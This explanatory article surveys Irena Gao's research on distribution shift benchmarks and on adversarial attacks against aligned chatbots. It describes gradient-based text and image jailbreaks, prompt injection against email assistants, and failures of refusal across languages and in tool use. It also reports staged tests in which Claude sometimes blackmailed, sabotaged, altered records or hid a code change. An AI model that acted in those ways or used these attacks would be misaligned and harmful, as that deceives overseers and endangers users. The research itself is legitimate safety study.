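# Irena Gao's research on distribution shift and on attacks against aligned models

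## Irena Gao's work and the two kinds of robustness it studies

Irena Gao is a machine learning researcher and doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University. Gao has co-written studies of how machine learning models fail, mostly in two situations: when the data differs from what the model was trained on, and when someone deliberately designs an input to break it. A model that keeps working in such situations is called robust. The two situations need different experiments, and a model can do well in one and badly in the other.

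### Career and papers

Gao's CV is undated, and its latest entries are from 2023. Gao studied at Stanford from 2018 to 2023, for a bachelor's degree in computer science and, from 2021, a master's in statistics. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, advised Gao's undergraduate thesis and co-authored four of the papers below. In 2022 Gao interned at Microsoft Research under Marco Tulio Ribeiro. Gao's 2023 paper on testing vision models probably grew out of that internship, since Ribeiro is its last author.

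Gao began doctoral study in 2023 with Carlos Guestrin as rotation adviser, the head of a research group in which a new student works for a trial period. Gao seems to have stayed with Guestrin, whose Stanford University faculty profile, *Carlos Ernesto Guestrin*, shows the 2025–26 courses as current and still lists Gao as a doctoral advisee. Gao does not appear to have set out personal views on AI risk or alignment in any talk, post or interview, and the joint papers don't establish what those views are.

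The earliest paper on the CV, from 2020, studies human teams. Nearly all the later ones are about how models fail. WILDS (2021) is a benchmark, a fixed collection of data and scoring rules that researchers use to compare methods. Its data come from real cases where conditions changed between training and use. WILDS 2.0 (2022) adds unlabelled data. Five more papers followed in 2023. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* is about altering training examples so that a model performs better on data from new sources. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* describes a way for people to search for an image model's mistakes. OpenFlamingo is an open-source counterpart to Flamingo, a Google model that takes images and text as input and writes text. CREPE tests whether models that link pictures with text can recognise how the parts of a scene fit together. In *Are aligned neural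 networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make chatbots produce text that their developers had trained them not to produce.

Later work has moved towards checking live services. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether a company that hosts a language model is serving the model it advertises. In this setting, the prompts stay the same but the model may have changed. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) reports a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to get bad answers from a system.

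In machine learning papers, the first author has usually done most of the work, the last is usually a senior supervisor, and an asterisk marks people who contributed equally. The venues in the table are the main conferences in machine learning and computer vision, apart from one preprint and one medical journal.

| Paper | Year and venue | Gao's place among the authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WILDS | 2021, ICML | Tenth of 23 |
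| WILDS 2.0 | 2022, ICLR | Fourth of 20, one of four equal lead authors |
| Targeted augmentations | 2023, ICML | First of 5, equal with Shiori Sagawa |
| Adaptive testing of vision models | 2023, ICCV | First of 4 |
| CREPE | 2023, CVPR | Fifth of 6 |
| Carlini and colleagues, on adversarial alignment | 2023, NeurIPS | Fifth of 11 |
| OpenFlamingo | 2023, preprint | Second of 16, equal first with Anas Awadalla |
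| Gao and colleagues, on model equality testing | 2025, ICLR | First of 3 |
| Chang and colleagues, on ChatGPT in medicine | 2025, *npj Digital Medicine* | 39th of 80 |

The CV omits one author of WILDS, which would make Gao ninth of 22; the published paper has 23. The medical paper is too recent for the CV, and its link to this Irena Gao comes from the page *Irena Gao* on the author index csauthors.net. That page also lists three papers from 2016 to 2020 that are not on the CV, so the index may not match names perfectly. Gao's position on the medical paper, 39th of 80, means little because the middle of the author list is in alphabetical order by first name.

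Gao's contribution varies across the nine papers in the table, which should not be read as one person's research programme. It is clearest in the papers on targeted augmentations, adaptive testing and model equality testing, and it is large in WILDS 2.0 and OpenFlamingo. It is hardest to identify in the paper most directly about alignment, where seven of the eleven authors, including Nicholas Carlini, were at Google DeepMind and Gao was the only one at Stanford. Four of the eleven (Gao, Awadalla, Pang Wei Koh and Ludwig Schmidt) also worked on OpenFlamingo. Koh is Gao's most frequent collaborator and co-authored five of the nine papers.

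### Training data, test data and distribution shift

A machine learning model learns from examples. Take a spam filter. Its developers collect, say, 100,000 emails from the staff of one company and have people label each as spam or not. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that its answers agree with the labels as often as possible. In the usual method, standard training or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the quantity to make small is the average error over the training data:

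(1/n) × [loss(x₁) + loss(x₂) + … + loss(xₙ)]

where n is the number of emails and loss(x) is a measure of how wrong the model is on email x.

A model with a low training error might simply have memorised the emails, so developers hold some of the labelled emails back as test data and measure the error on those. If the filter labels 98% of them correctly, it has learned something that carries over to new emails.

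An email filter might be trained on one company's email and score 98% on test emails from the same company. Statisticians describe a source of data as a probability distribution, which fixes how likely each possible input is. The company's email is one such distribution, P. The training and test data are both samples from P, so the 98% estimates how well the filter does on other emails from P. If a school installs the filter, the emails come from another distribution, Q, with more messages from parents, more timetables and fewer invoices. Distribution shift is this difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Emails from P are in-distribution, and emails from Q are out-of-distribution. A group of data with a common origin, such as one company's email or one hospital's scans, is a domain.

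One reason the filter does worse at the school is that the average error depends only on whether its answers are right, not on how it reaches them. Suppose that every email in the company's data with the firm's standard signature is genuine. A filter that relies on the signature scores very well on that data, and nothing in the data shows that the signature is a poor thing to rely on. The signature never appears in the school's email, so the filter loses its best clue there.

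Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on a domain that is already in the training data. If 95% of the emails come from the head office and 5% from a branch abroad, a filter that is always right about the head office's emails and right half the time about the branch's has an accuracy of 97.5%. But for a customer whose email resembles the branch's, the filter will be right only about half the time.

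### What alignment training does

Large language models start with a different kind of training, in which they learn to predict the next word of a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet. Carlini and colleagues note that a model at this stage does not reliably follow instructions, probably because internet text has few instructions with answers attached. They add that it also reproduces the text's biases, insults and profanity.

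Developers deal with both by training the model further, which is called fine-tuning. In instruction tuning the new examples are tasks described as instructions, together with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely and the ones they dislike less likely. The aim, in a phrase that has become standard, is a model that is "helpful and harmless": it should answer ordinary questions well and refuse requests that could cause harm. Alignment training, as the term is used here, covers both methods. (In other writing "alignment" is often broader and takes in the question of what goals an AI system has.)

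Alignment training also relies on examples. Annotators can judge only so many outputs, on prompts that somebody chose or collected, and developers hope the model's refusals will carry over to everything else people type. So it is reasonable to ask of a chatbot, as of a spam filter, how far its good behaviour extends beyond the examples it was trained on.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input optimised to make a model behave in a way its developer did not want. Training adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its error on a fixed set of examples. An attack uses a similar process, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input until the model does what the attacker wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the weights and so compute at each step which small change to the input helps most. An attacker who can only send inputs and look at the outputs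 has a harder job.

Researchers have known about the weakness since about 2013. Early work on image classifiers showed that a minimal change to a picture could make a model assign it any label the attacker chose. Carlini and colleagues write that it is possible to construct an input that makes nearly any trained neural network produce any chosen behaviour. Later work found adversarial examples for text, in tasks including question answering and sentiment analysis.

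People can also talk chatbots into producing harmful text. In an early trick with ChatGPT, users claimed to be researchers studying harmful language and asked for test cases of what a model should never write. Such jailbreaks are ordinary sentences that people write, and the many anecdotes about them are hard to study systematically. The inputs in the 2023 paper instead come from an optimisation procedure and need not mean anything to a human reader. Carlini and colleagues study what they call adversarial alignment, which is whether an aligned model stays aligned on worst-case inputs.

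### Natural shift and worst-case inputs

When the school installs a spam filter trained on company email, the filter makes more mistakes on parents' emails because they are unfamiliar. This is a natural shift, since nobody is trying to defeat the filter. In an adversarial attack, a spammer gets hold of the same filter and rewrites one advertisement repeatedly, changing a word or a link each time, until a version gets through. That version may also be out-of-distribution, but the two cases differ in how the input is selected. The spammer keeps an email because the filter gets it wrong, whereas the parents' emails arrive regardless of how the filter classifies them.

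To test robustness to a natural shift, an experiment still has to measure the average of loss(x), but over inputs from the new distribution Q. To test worst-case robustness, it has to measure the maximum of loss(x) over every input the adversary can submit. Unlike the average, this maximum doesn't depend on how common each input is.

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one in a million of the messages people ordinarily send. A tester who tries 10,000 ordinary messages has about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful answer, and will most likely report a perfect score. That score is close to the true average, but anyone who finds one of the rare bad messages can send it as often as they like. Conversely, a vision model hardened against tiny changes to individual pixels can still fail on photographs taken in fog.

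The two kinds of experiment also differ in what can be concluded from a good result. A sample from Q gives an estimate of the average with a margin of error, which shrinks as the sample grows. A search for the maximum is conclusive only if it finds a failing input. If it finds none, either no such input exists or the search was too weak to find it. For small networks, formal verification, a mathematical proof covering every allowed input, can sometimes decide which. Where verification is infeasible, adversarial examples give only a lower bound on how badly the model can fail. This remains a problem for language models. Carlini and colleagues found that the text attacks of 2023 missed harmful inputs that the researchers knew existed.

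It is fair to judge a chatbot by its worst case, even on gibberish that no customer would ever type, partly because some people have a reason to look for such strings. The attacker may be a user who wants instructions for building a bomb, or it may be a stranger. An assistant that reads its owner's email also reads messages from strangers, and one of those could contain text built to hijack the assistant and make it forward the owner's correspondence. In this case, called a prompt injection attack, the user is the victim.

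Studying the worst case can also be useful when there is no attacker. Engineers might study how a self-driving car behaves in the worst possible circumstances to find its limits, even if they don't believe anybody wants to crash it. Carlini and colleagues say this is mainly why they use adversarial examples. They also note that a single successful attack could be devastating if some alignment researchers are right to expect sufficiently advanced models to pose an existential risk. The argument from email assistants doesn't depend on that prediction, and it seems sufficient for any system that reads text from strangers and can act on it. For a model that sorts one laboratory's own photographs, the objection is fair, and average performance is probably what matters.

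Measuring the average is also difficult because someone has to choose Q. A researcher can easily create a shift by blurring photographs or adding noise to them, but a model that performs well on blurred photographs may not perform well on images from a new hospital's scanner. The direct way to find out is to collect scans from that hospital and test the model on them.

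## Benchmarks built from real-world distribution shifts

The WILDS benchmark contains ten datasets. In each one, the test data come from different sources than the training data, or from the same sources in different proportions. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled it with researchers from the fields concerned, who often had to deal with such shifts in their own work. (The years given here for WILDS and its sequel are those of the preprints. The conference versions came out a year later.)

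### Data as a mixture of domains

In WILDS, all the data for a task come from a set of domains, and each domain d has a fixed probability distribution P_d. A dataset mixes the domains in certain proportions:

P = Σ_d q_d P_d

Here q_d is the share of the data from domain d. Training and test data have the same P_d but different q_d.

In one WILDS task, a model predicts whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains tumour. The patches come from five Dutch hospitals. Three supply the training data, a fourth supplies data for choosing between versions of a model, and the fifth supplies the test data. Koh and colleagues use the term domain generalization for cases like this, where all the test domains are new. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training, but the proportions change. The aim is then usually to do well even on the domain where the model does worst. Some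 tasks combine the two. For example, a model that classifies land use in satellite images is tested on later years than it trained on, and it also has to do well in every region of the world.

The formula does not limit how much a new domain can differ from the others. If the fifth hospital's slides could look like anything, no method would work, so the benchmark relies on the domains being related.

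### Choosing the datasets and measuring the drop

Koh and colleagues had three criteria for including a dataset. Models had to perform much worse under the shift than without it. The data split and evaluation metric had to match a real use. The problem also had to look solvable, so the training data had to come from several domains, with each example labelled by domain. For example, a model trained on slides from only one hospital could not learn that stain colour varies between hospitals.

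The fair way to measure how much a distribution shift lowers performance is to keep the test data fixed and change the training data. The common method instead compares a model's score on held-out data from its training domains with its score on the new domain, but the new domain may simply be harder. In the WILDS wheat task, models learn to find wheat heads in European fields and are tested on fields in North America. If wheat grows more densely there, even a model trained on North American fields would score lower, so part of the measured drop would not be due to the shift.

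Koh and colleagues left a dataset of New York police stops out of their benchmark because distribution shift didn't cause its gaps in accuracy. The task was to predict whether a suspect had a weapon, and accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations. But models trained specifically on the groups with the lowest accuracy did no better on those groups.

On the tumour task, models with standard training scored 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the fifth hospital. For a fairer comparison, Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. So about 12 points of the 23-point drop are clearly due to the shift, and probably more, since one slide is not much to learn from. A hospital picked at random would probably have shown a smaller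 drop, because the researchers chose the fifth for having the most distinctive-looking slides. The same models scored 84.9% at the fourth hospital, although that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers also used it to decide when to stop training.

The scores below are for standard training, except in the last column. Each task has its own metric, so scores are comparable only within a row.

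| Task | What changes | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Best of three robustness methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal species in camera-trap photos | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Tumour in tissue patches | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Genetic treatment in cell images | Experimental batch | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 |
| Biological activity of molecules | Molecular structure | 34.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 |
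| Wheat heads in field photos | Country | 63.3 | 49.6 | 47.9 |
| Toxic comments | Demographic group mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Wealth from satellite images | Country, urban or rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Star ratings of reviews | Reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Code completion | Code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

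### Average and worst-group accuracy

The largest gap in the table is for toxic comments, and it arises without a new domain. The classifier labeled 92.2% of comments correctly on average. Koh and colleagues also measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, such as Muslim, female or Black. Accuracy in the worst group was 56.0%, slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

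Average accuracy can also lead a developer to pick the wrong model. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 comments don't mention religion and 100 do. Model A correctly classifies 95% of the 900 and 55% of the 100, while model B correctly classifies 90% of the 900 and 80% of the 100. Model A has the higher average, 91% to 89%, even though it is much less accurate on comments that mention religion.

Model A: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91%

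Model B: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89%

A developer who compares averages will choose A. Judged by the worst group, B wins by 25 points.

Koh and colleagues tried three training methods meant to help with distribution shift. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's features. IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. Group DRO minimises the loss on the training domain where it is currently highest, rather than the average loss.

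CORAL, IRM and Group DRO mostly failed to beat standard training. On the tumour task all three did worse, and CORAL fell to 59.5%. The clear exception was toxicity, where Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. This makes sense, since the weak group was already in the training data and a method could give it more weight, which isn't possible with the unseen hospital in the tumour task. CORAL and IRM also reached about 66% on toxicity, but only because their implementation showed the model more examples from the minority group. In the sequel to WILDS, standard training with balanced classes got 66.6%.

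### Adding unlabelled data

Labels are expensive because a pathologist has to mark each tumour by hand, but hospitals collect unlabelled slides all the time. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) therefore added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets, creating WILDS 2.0. They ran more than 600 experiments with three kinds of methods: making features similar across domains, training a model on its own predictions for the unlabelled examples, and pre-training on the unlabelled data before training on the labelled data.

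Most of the methods didn't beat standard training. Bad implementations probably don't explain this, since nearly all of the methods did beat it on an older benchmark, where models trained on photographs are tested on sketches. The unlabelled data did contain useful information. When Sagawa and colleagues added the true labels for the extra wildlife photos to standard training, the score on new cameras rose from 32.2 to 44.0. Without those labels, none of the methods achieved any of that gain.

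The tumour task was one of the two clear successes. Standard training scored 70.8% at the fifth hospital. Data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) raised this to 82.0%. Pre-training with SwAV, which learns to group similar images without labels, raised it to 91.4%. The spread between repeated runs fell from about 7 points to 2.

The general-purpose augmentation happened to suit this task because it included random colour changes, and these hospitals differ mainly in staining. SwAV used 600,000 unlabelled patches from the test hospital. A developer could realistically get those, but its gain is little evidence of how it would perform at a hospital that has supplied no data. On the wealth-mapping task, SwAV also had unlabelled images from the test countries, but it did slightly worse than standard training, at 0.45 against 0.49.

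### Targeted augmentations

In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) asked how to choose data augmentations deliberately. They sorted input features by whether they help predict the label in every domain and whether they vary between domains. In a camera-trap photo, the animal helps predict the label and doesn't depend on the camera. The direction it faces doesn't depend on the camera either, but it doesn't help predict the label. The exact arrangement of trees behind the animal depends on the camera and is useless for prediction anywhere else. The habitat also depends on the camera, but it is useful everywhere, because an African elephant is very unlikely to turn up in a Guatemalan forest.

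A targeted augmentation randomises background features that don't help prediction, such as the particular trees in a camera's view, and keeps those that do, such as the habitat. For wildlife photos, Gao and colleagues cut out the animal and pasted it onto a background from another training camera that had also photographed that species. For tumour images, they varied the stain colours but kept the shapes of the cells. For a new dataset of bird calls, they pasted each call onto other recordings from the same region.

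They analyse why this helps in a linear model, where the label is

y = β_obj · x_obj + β_robust · μ_robust + random error

Here x_obj describes the animal and μ_robust describes the camera's habitat, which is available to the model only through noisy features. Each camera also has attributes that don't affect y, such as its trees. Trees and habitat are unrelated across all possible cameras, but among the ten training cameras each arrangement of trees occurs with exactly one habitat, so the model can learn to infer the habitat from the trees. More photos from the same ten cameras would not remove this correlation, which requires more cameras or randomised trees to break.

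The theorems quantify the error this causes. Let D be the number of training domains, p the number of features that vary between them, and C the extra error, compared with the best possible model, of a model that ignores those features.

- Without augmentation, the expected extra error is at least C × (1 − D/p) when D is smaller than p.
- With an augmentation that randomises everything that varies, habitat included, it is exactly C, however many domains there are.
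- With a targeted augmentation, it shrinks roughly as log(D)/D once D is large enough compared with the number of useful features.

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 5 useful and 500 useless features that vary between domains. With those values and 200 training domains, the theorems give an extra error of at least 60% of C without augmentation and at most about 6% of C with targeted augmentation. The proofs assume unlimited data from each domain and new domains from the same source as the training domains. A test hospital chosen for looking unusual doesn't fit the second assumption very well.

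The experimental results match the theory. Targeted augmentation scored higher out of domain than the best alternative tested, with 36.5 versus 33.3 on wildlife, 90.5% versus 75.3% on tumours, and 37.8 versus 31.8 on bird calls. The tumour gain is smaller when measured against the 82.0% that Sagawa and colleagues had already reached with generic augmentation, although scores on this task vary a lot between runs.

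A further test measured how much it matters to preserve the habitat. Pasting animals onto any background raised the wildlife score from 30.2 to 34.7, and restricting the backgrounds to suitable cameras added another 1.8. For bird calls, pasting onto recordings from any region, with some random variation in loudness, raised the score from 27.8 to 33.7, and keeping to the right region added another 4.1. Most of the gain therefore came from randomising the background, and a smaller part came from doing so selectively. This approach requires knowing beforehand which features are useless.

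### What the benchmarks leave out, and larger models

Koh and colleagues selected datasets for WILDS that showed performance drops, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often real shifts reduce performance. They also looked at several other shifts, including some in Amazon and Yelp reviews, and found only modest drops.

WILDS also tests roughly one strength of each shift. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added noise to images of handwritten digits in ten steps. Of the small networks they trained in the standard way, the best at step four averaged 77.8% accuracy there and 47.7% at step five. Digits with artificial noise are very different from hospital slides, but the result is a reason to be cautious about a good score at one new hospital.

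A bigger problem is that the WILDS baseline models are small by current standards, and the tumour model had no pre-training. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, an OpenAI model pre-trained on images and captions from the internet. It scored 96.0% at the fifth hospital without augmentation and 97.1% with the stain changes, nearly closing the gap. On wildlife, CLIP scored 55.6 on familiar cameras and 43.5 on new ones, or 45.5 with targeted augmentation, so a large gap remained.

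More recent work also finds that pre-training helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that a smaller CLIP does poorly on the WILDS wildlife and satellite tasks before fine-tuning and much better afterward. But fine-tuning can also hurt performance. In *WildIng* (2026), which uses a different set of camera-trap photos, CLIP as released scored 39.1% and 34.7% on two test sets, but only 27.5% and 16.2% with a small add-on trained on other data.

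Large pathology models pre-trained on tissue slides still encode which hospital a slide came from. De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. The models' features predicted a slide's medical centre more accurately than its cancer type. When a classifier built on these features got the cancer type wrong, it was often because the slide resembled others from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later evaluation of 20 such models. None was fully robust to differences between centres, though models with more training data tended to do better. CLIP's 96% on a yes-or-no question at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that the general problem is solved.

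### Aligned models on unfamiliar inputs

The examples used in alignment training may not cover other languages or agent tasks, in which a model acts through software tools. A harmful request in Tajik still counts as a natural distribution shift if Tajik is the user's own language.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. An automatic classifier scored the responses, and the comparison has the same weakness as the wheat example, because the model may just be worse at Tajik. Such scores can mislead. In a study of Hausa, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model with no safety tuning looked very safe because it couldn't write fluent Hausa. Still, a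 rise from 5% to 92% is hard to explain by scoring errors alone.

For agent tasks, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave each request to five open models in three forms: as ordinary chat, with tools available (such as for making a wire transfer or changing a student's grade), and with tools plus pressure to comply. Fixed rules then checked each tool call for 20 forbidden actions. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call once it had tools, even without pressure.

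The model at 10%, Command R 7B, was not especially careful, since it used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the instructions cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Gupta and colleagues point out that their tool prompts also name the tools, so the change of wording may explain part of the gap. The models were also fairly small, and none of the calls was carried out. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a similar result, with a written refusal appearing in the same turn as 33.6% of harmful tool calls.

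Anthropic has reported a similar problem in its much larger models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the alignment data for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. In staged agent scenarios, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage. Training it on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of such behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

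A much less similar dataset, made up of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked at least as well. Three million tokens of these chats (a token is a word or part of one) did as much as 85 million tokens of the staged scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues also got a small improvement by adding descriptions of tools the model didn't need to ordinary harmful chat requests. This resembles a targeted augmentation, since the request stays the same while its surroundings vary.

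These are a developer's tests of its own models, using contrived scenarios that cover only a few kinds of misbehaviour. After the original blackmail test had largely stopped producing failures, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records and hiding a change to code.

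## Experiments that attack aligned models

Unlike the tests of aligned models described so far, those that Carlini and colleagues ran in 2023 used inputs optimised to make a model fail, to see whether alignment training still works under attack. Their text attacks mostly failed, but their image attacks succeeded every time.

### The threat model and the success test

The attacks were white-box, and any input that worked counted, as long as the attacker wrote only inside the user's messages. A chatbot application puts markers between messages to show whose turn it is, and the attacker could not change the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This makes the attack harder, because the marker sits between the adversarial text and the model's output, while earlier text attacks had assumed that nothing separates them.

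For each trial, Carlini and colleagues took a harmless conversation from a public dataset and chose a toxic target one to three tokens long. An attack succeeded if the target appeared anywhere in the reply. A program can check this, which is the main reason they chose toxic language over, for example, dangerous instructions. The test is crude. It counted one Vicuna reply as a success even though the insult was followed by a claim to be kidding and an offer to help. They found fewer than ten such cases among the outputs they read.

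The attacks optimised for only the opening words of the reply, since optimising for a long reply takes far more computation. This was enough because a model that began with harmful text kept producing it.

### Text attacks that mostly failed

Carlini and colleagues used two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, with up to 30 adversarial tokens each. They placed these tokens either before or after the user's question. They ran the attacks on GPT-2 and the newer LLaMA, neither of which had alignment training, and on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to be a harmless chatbot.

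| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

ARCA, the stronger attack, succeeded at best 8% of the time on the aligned model Vicuna, against 61% on the unaligned LLaMA. This is limited evidence for alignment training, because the gap appears only when the adversarial tokens come after the question. When they come before it, ARCA did slightly better on Vicuna (6%) than on LLaMA (2%), so the distance between the attack and the reply probably protected the models in that case.

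### A control with known solutions

Carlini and colleagues ran the attacks on problems they already knew had a solution, to check whether ARCA was too weak to find the inputs that would break Vicuna.

Carlini and colleagues built these problems by brute force. After the word "Barack", a language model nearly always continues with "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the most likely continuation is a closing bracket. To find such cases, they took many snippets from Wikipedia, put huge numbers of token sequences in front of each (a random million where there were too many to try them all), and recorded which rare continuations came up. They kept targets with a probability of about one in a million. They already knew a sequence that produced each target, so a perfect attack would score 100%.

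ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems with known solutions, and GBDA solved 3.1%. Given ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, ARCA solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. Since these attacks miss most solutions known to exist, their failure to find one doesn't show that a model has none. The 8% success rate on Vicuna is therefore weak evidence that Vicuna is robust.

The control doesn't measure how robust Vicuna is either. ARCA found about a ninth of the solutions in the control, but that fraction can't be used to infer a true rate of around 70% on Vicuna. The control used GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute, and its targets were rare, harmless tokens chosen to be hard. With toxic targets, ARCA had succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues' argument needs only their claim that an attack which fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to do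 better on a harder model, and that claim seems right.

### Image attacks that always succeeded

The image experiments used three open vision-language models: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter. Each turns a picture into a list of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the words. The success test was the same as before, but the attacker now changed the picture instead of the text.

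The attack succeeded in 100% of trials on all three models. MiniGPT-4 is the most informative case because its language model is Vicuna, and its developers froze Vicuna's weights when they added vision. The alignment training that had withstood the text attacks was therefore still in place, but it gave no protection. The researchers attacked two versions of MiniGPT-4, one with instruction tuning and one with RLHF, and found them about equally easy to break.

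Carlini and colleagues measured how much each image had to change by its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The average distance was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA-Adapter. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but these distances differ by a factor of about three to five. They could not explain the difference.

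Pixels are easier to optimise than words because they can change by small amounts. An attacker can use the gradient to find whether each pixel should be brighter or darker to make the target output more likely, adjust all of them slightly, then recalculate and repeat. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such models, has about 150,000 numbers to adjust. A token has to be replaced whole, and a gradient calculated at "cat" is a poor guide to the effect of replacing it with "treaty". Trying every combination is also infeasible, because LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹³⁵ sequences of 30 tokens.

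The paper's citation "Gao et al., 2023" refers to the LLaMA-Adapter V2 paper, by Peng Gao and others, not to work by Irena Gao. The results don't include OpenFlamingo, the vision-language model that Irena Gao helped to build.

### Limits of the 2023 experiments

The models were small and open, and the attacks needed their weights. Carlini and colleagues say that the attacks would not apply directly to a production model such as GPT-4. Anyone with the weights of an open aligned model could use the unaligned base model instead, so the practical danger in 2023 was low.

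The image attack started from random noise and had practically no limit on how far it could change the picture. The distances turned out to be small, but the 100% success rate does not apply to ordinary-looking photographs. The toxicity test measures rude words better than danger. In one example, a model that had refused to give advice on getting away with murder gave it after the attack, but the advice was poor. The paper is also unclear about which version of Vicuna was attacked. Its results list only instruction tuning, but the link in its appendix leads to StableVicuna, a version with RLHF.

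### The conjecture about better text attacks

Carlini and colleagues end the paper by conjecturing that an improved text attack "may be able to induce harmful output in an otherwise aligned language model". Their evidence is that the image attacks succeeded and that the text attacks failed on solvable problems.

Neither the image result nor the control fully establishes that text can make an aligned model misbehave. A picture reaches the language model as vectors, the same kind of object that words become, so the image result shows that some vectors make an aligned model misbehave. But a picture can produce vectors that match no word, while a text attacker can use only the vectors in the vocabulary. Perhaps text can't reach any of the harmful vectors. The control shows that the attacks were weak, so better ones might succeed, but it doesn't show that any text would make Vicuna misbehave.

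As worded, though, the conjecture was very likely to be true. ARCA had already succeeded in 8% of trials, and people had been jailbreaking chatbots with ordinary sentences for months. It was still unclear whether an automatic attack could do so reliably.

In the same year, Andy Zou and others published an attack called GCG. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) write in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* that GCG found strings of text that worked across many harmful requests and transferred from open models to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. They also cite later work that questions how well such strings transfer.

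The text attack that Carlini and colleagues had hoped for, one as dependable as the attacks on images, does not yet exist. Three of the 2023 authors (Milad Nasr, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, but not Gao) returned to the subject in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which still describes gradient-based text attacks as unreliable. GCG needs about 256,000 queries to find 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues recommend attacks that work on the text directly: a language model that proposes and revises prompts, reinforcement learning, or people. The 2023 conjecture therefore came true, but mostly through different methods from those Carlini and colleagues had expected.

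### Whether image attacks transfer

A white-box attack on an open model would matter much more if the resulting image also worked on closed models. Images that fool one image classifier often fool others. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer in this way on more than 40 open vision-language models. Another model judged whether each reply was both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions, which is a stricter measure than checking for a toxic word.

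The attack broke every model whose internals were accessible, in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had gone through alignment training. This confirms the 2023 image result on a much larger scale. But the images rarely worked on other models. An image optimised against eight models at once broke all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

Attack images transferred only between near-copies of a model. The harmfulness score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on models that shared a starting point with the attacked model but had some extra training data. On the attacked model itself, the score was 87.5%. An image optimised against eight near-copies of a target worked almost as well as a direct attack. The risk is therefore greatest for a company that lightly fine-tunes a public model and deploys it. Schaeffer and colleagues report that serious efforts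 failed to find transferable images, but they don't claim that such images are impossible.

### Alignment training and the first words of a reply

In the 2023 experiments, controlling the opening of a reply was enough to control the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) offers an explanation. It finds that alignment training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, after which an aligned model writes much the same thing as the base model it came from. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment. In one experiment, just making an unaligned model more likely to open with a refusal brought its measured safety close to that of an aligned model.

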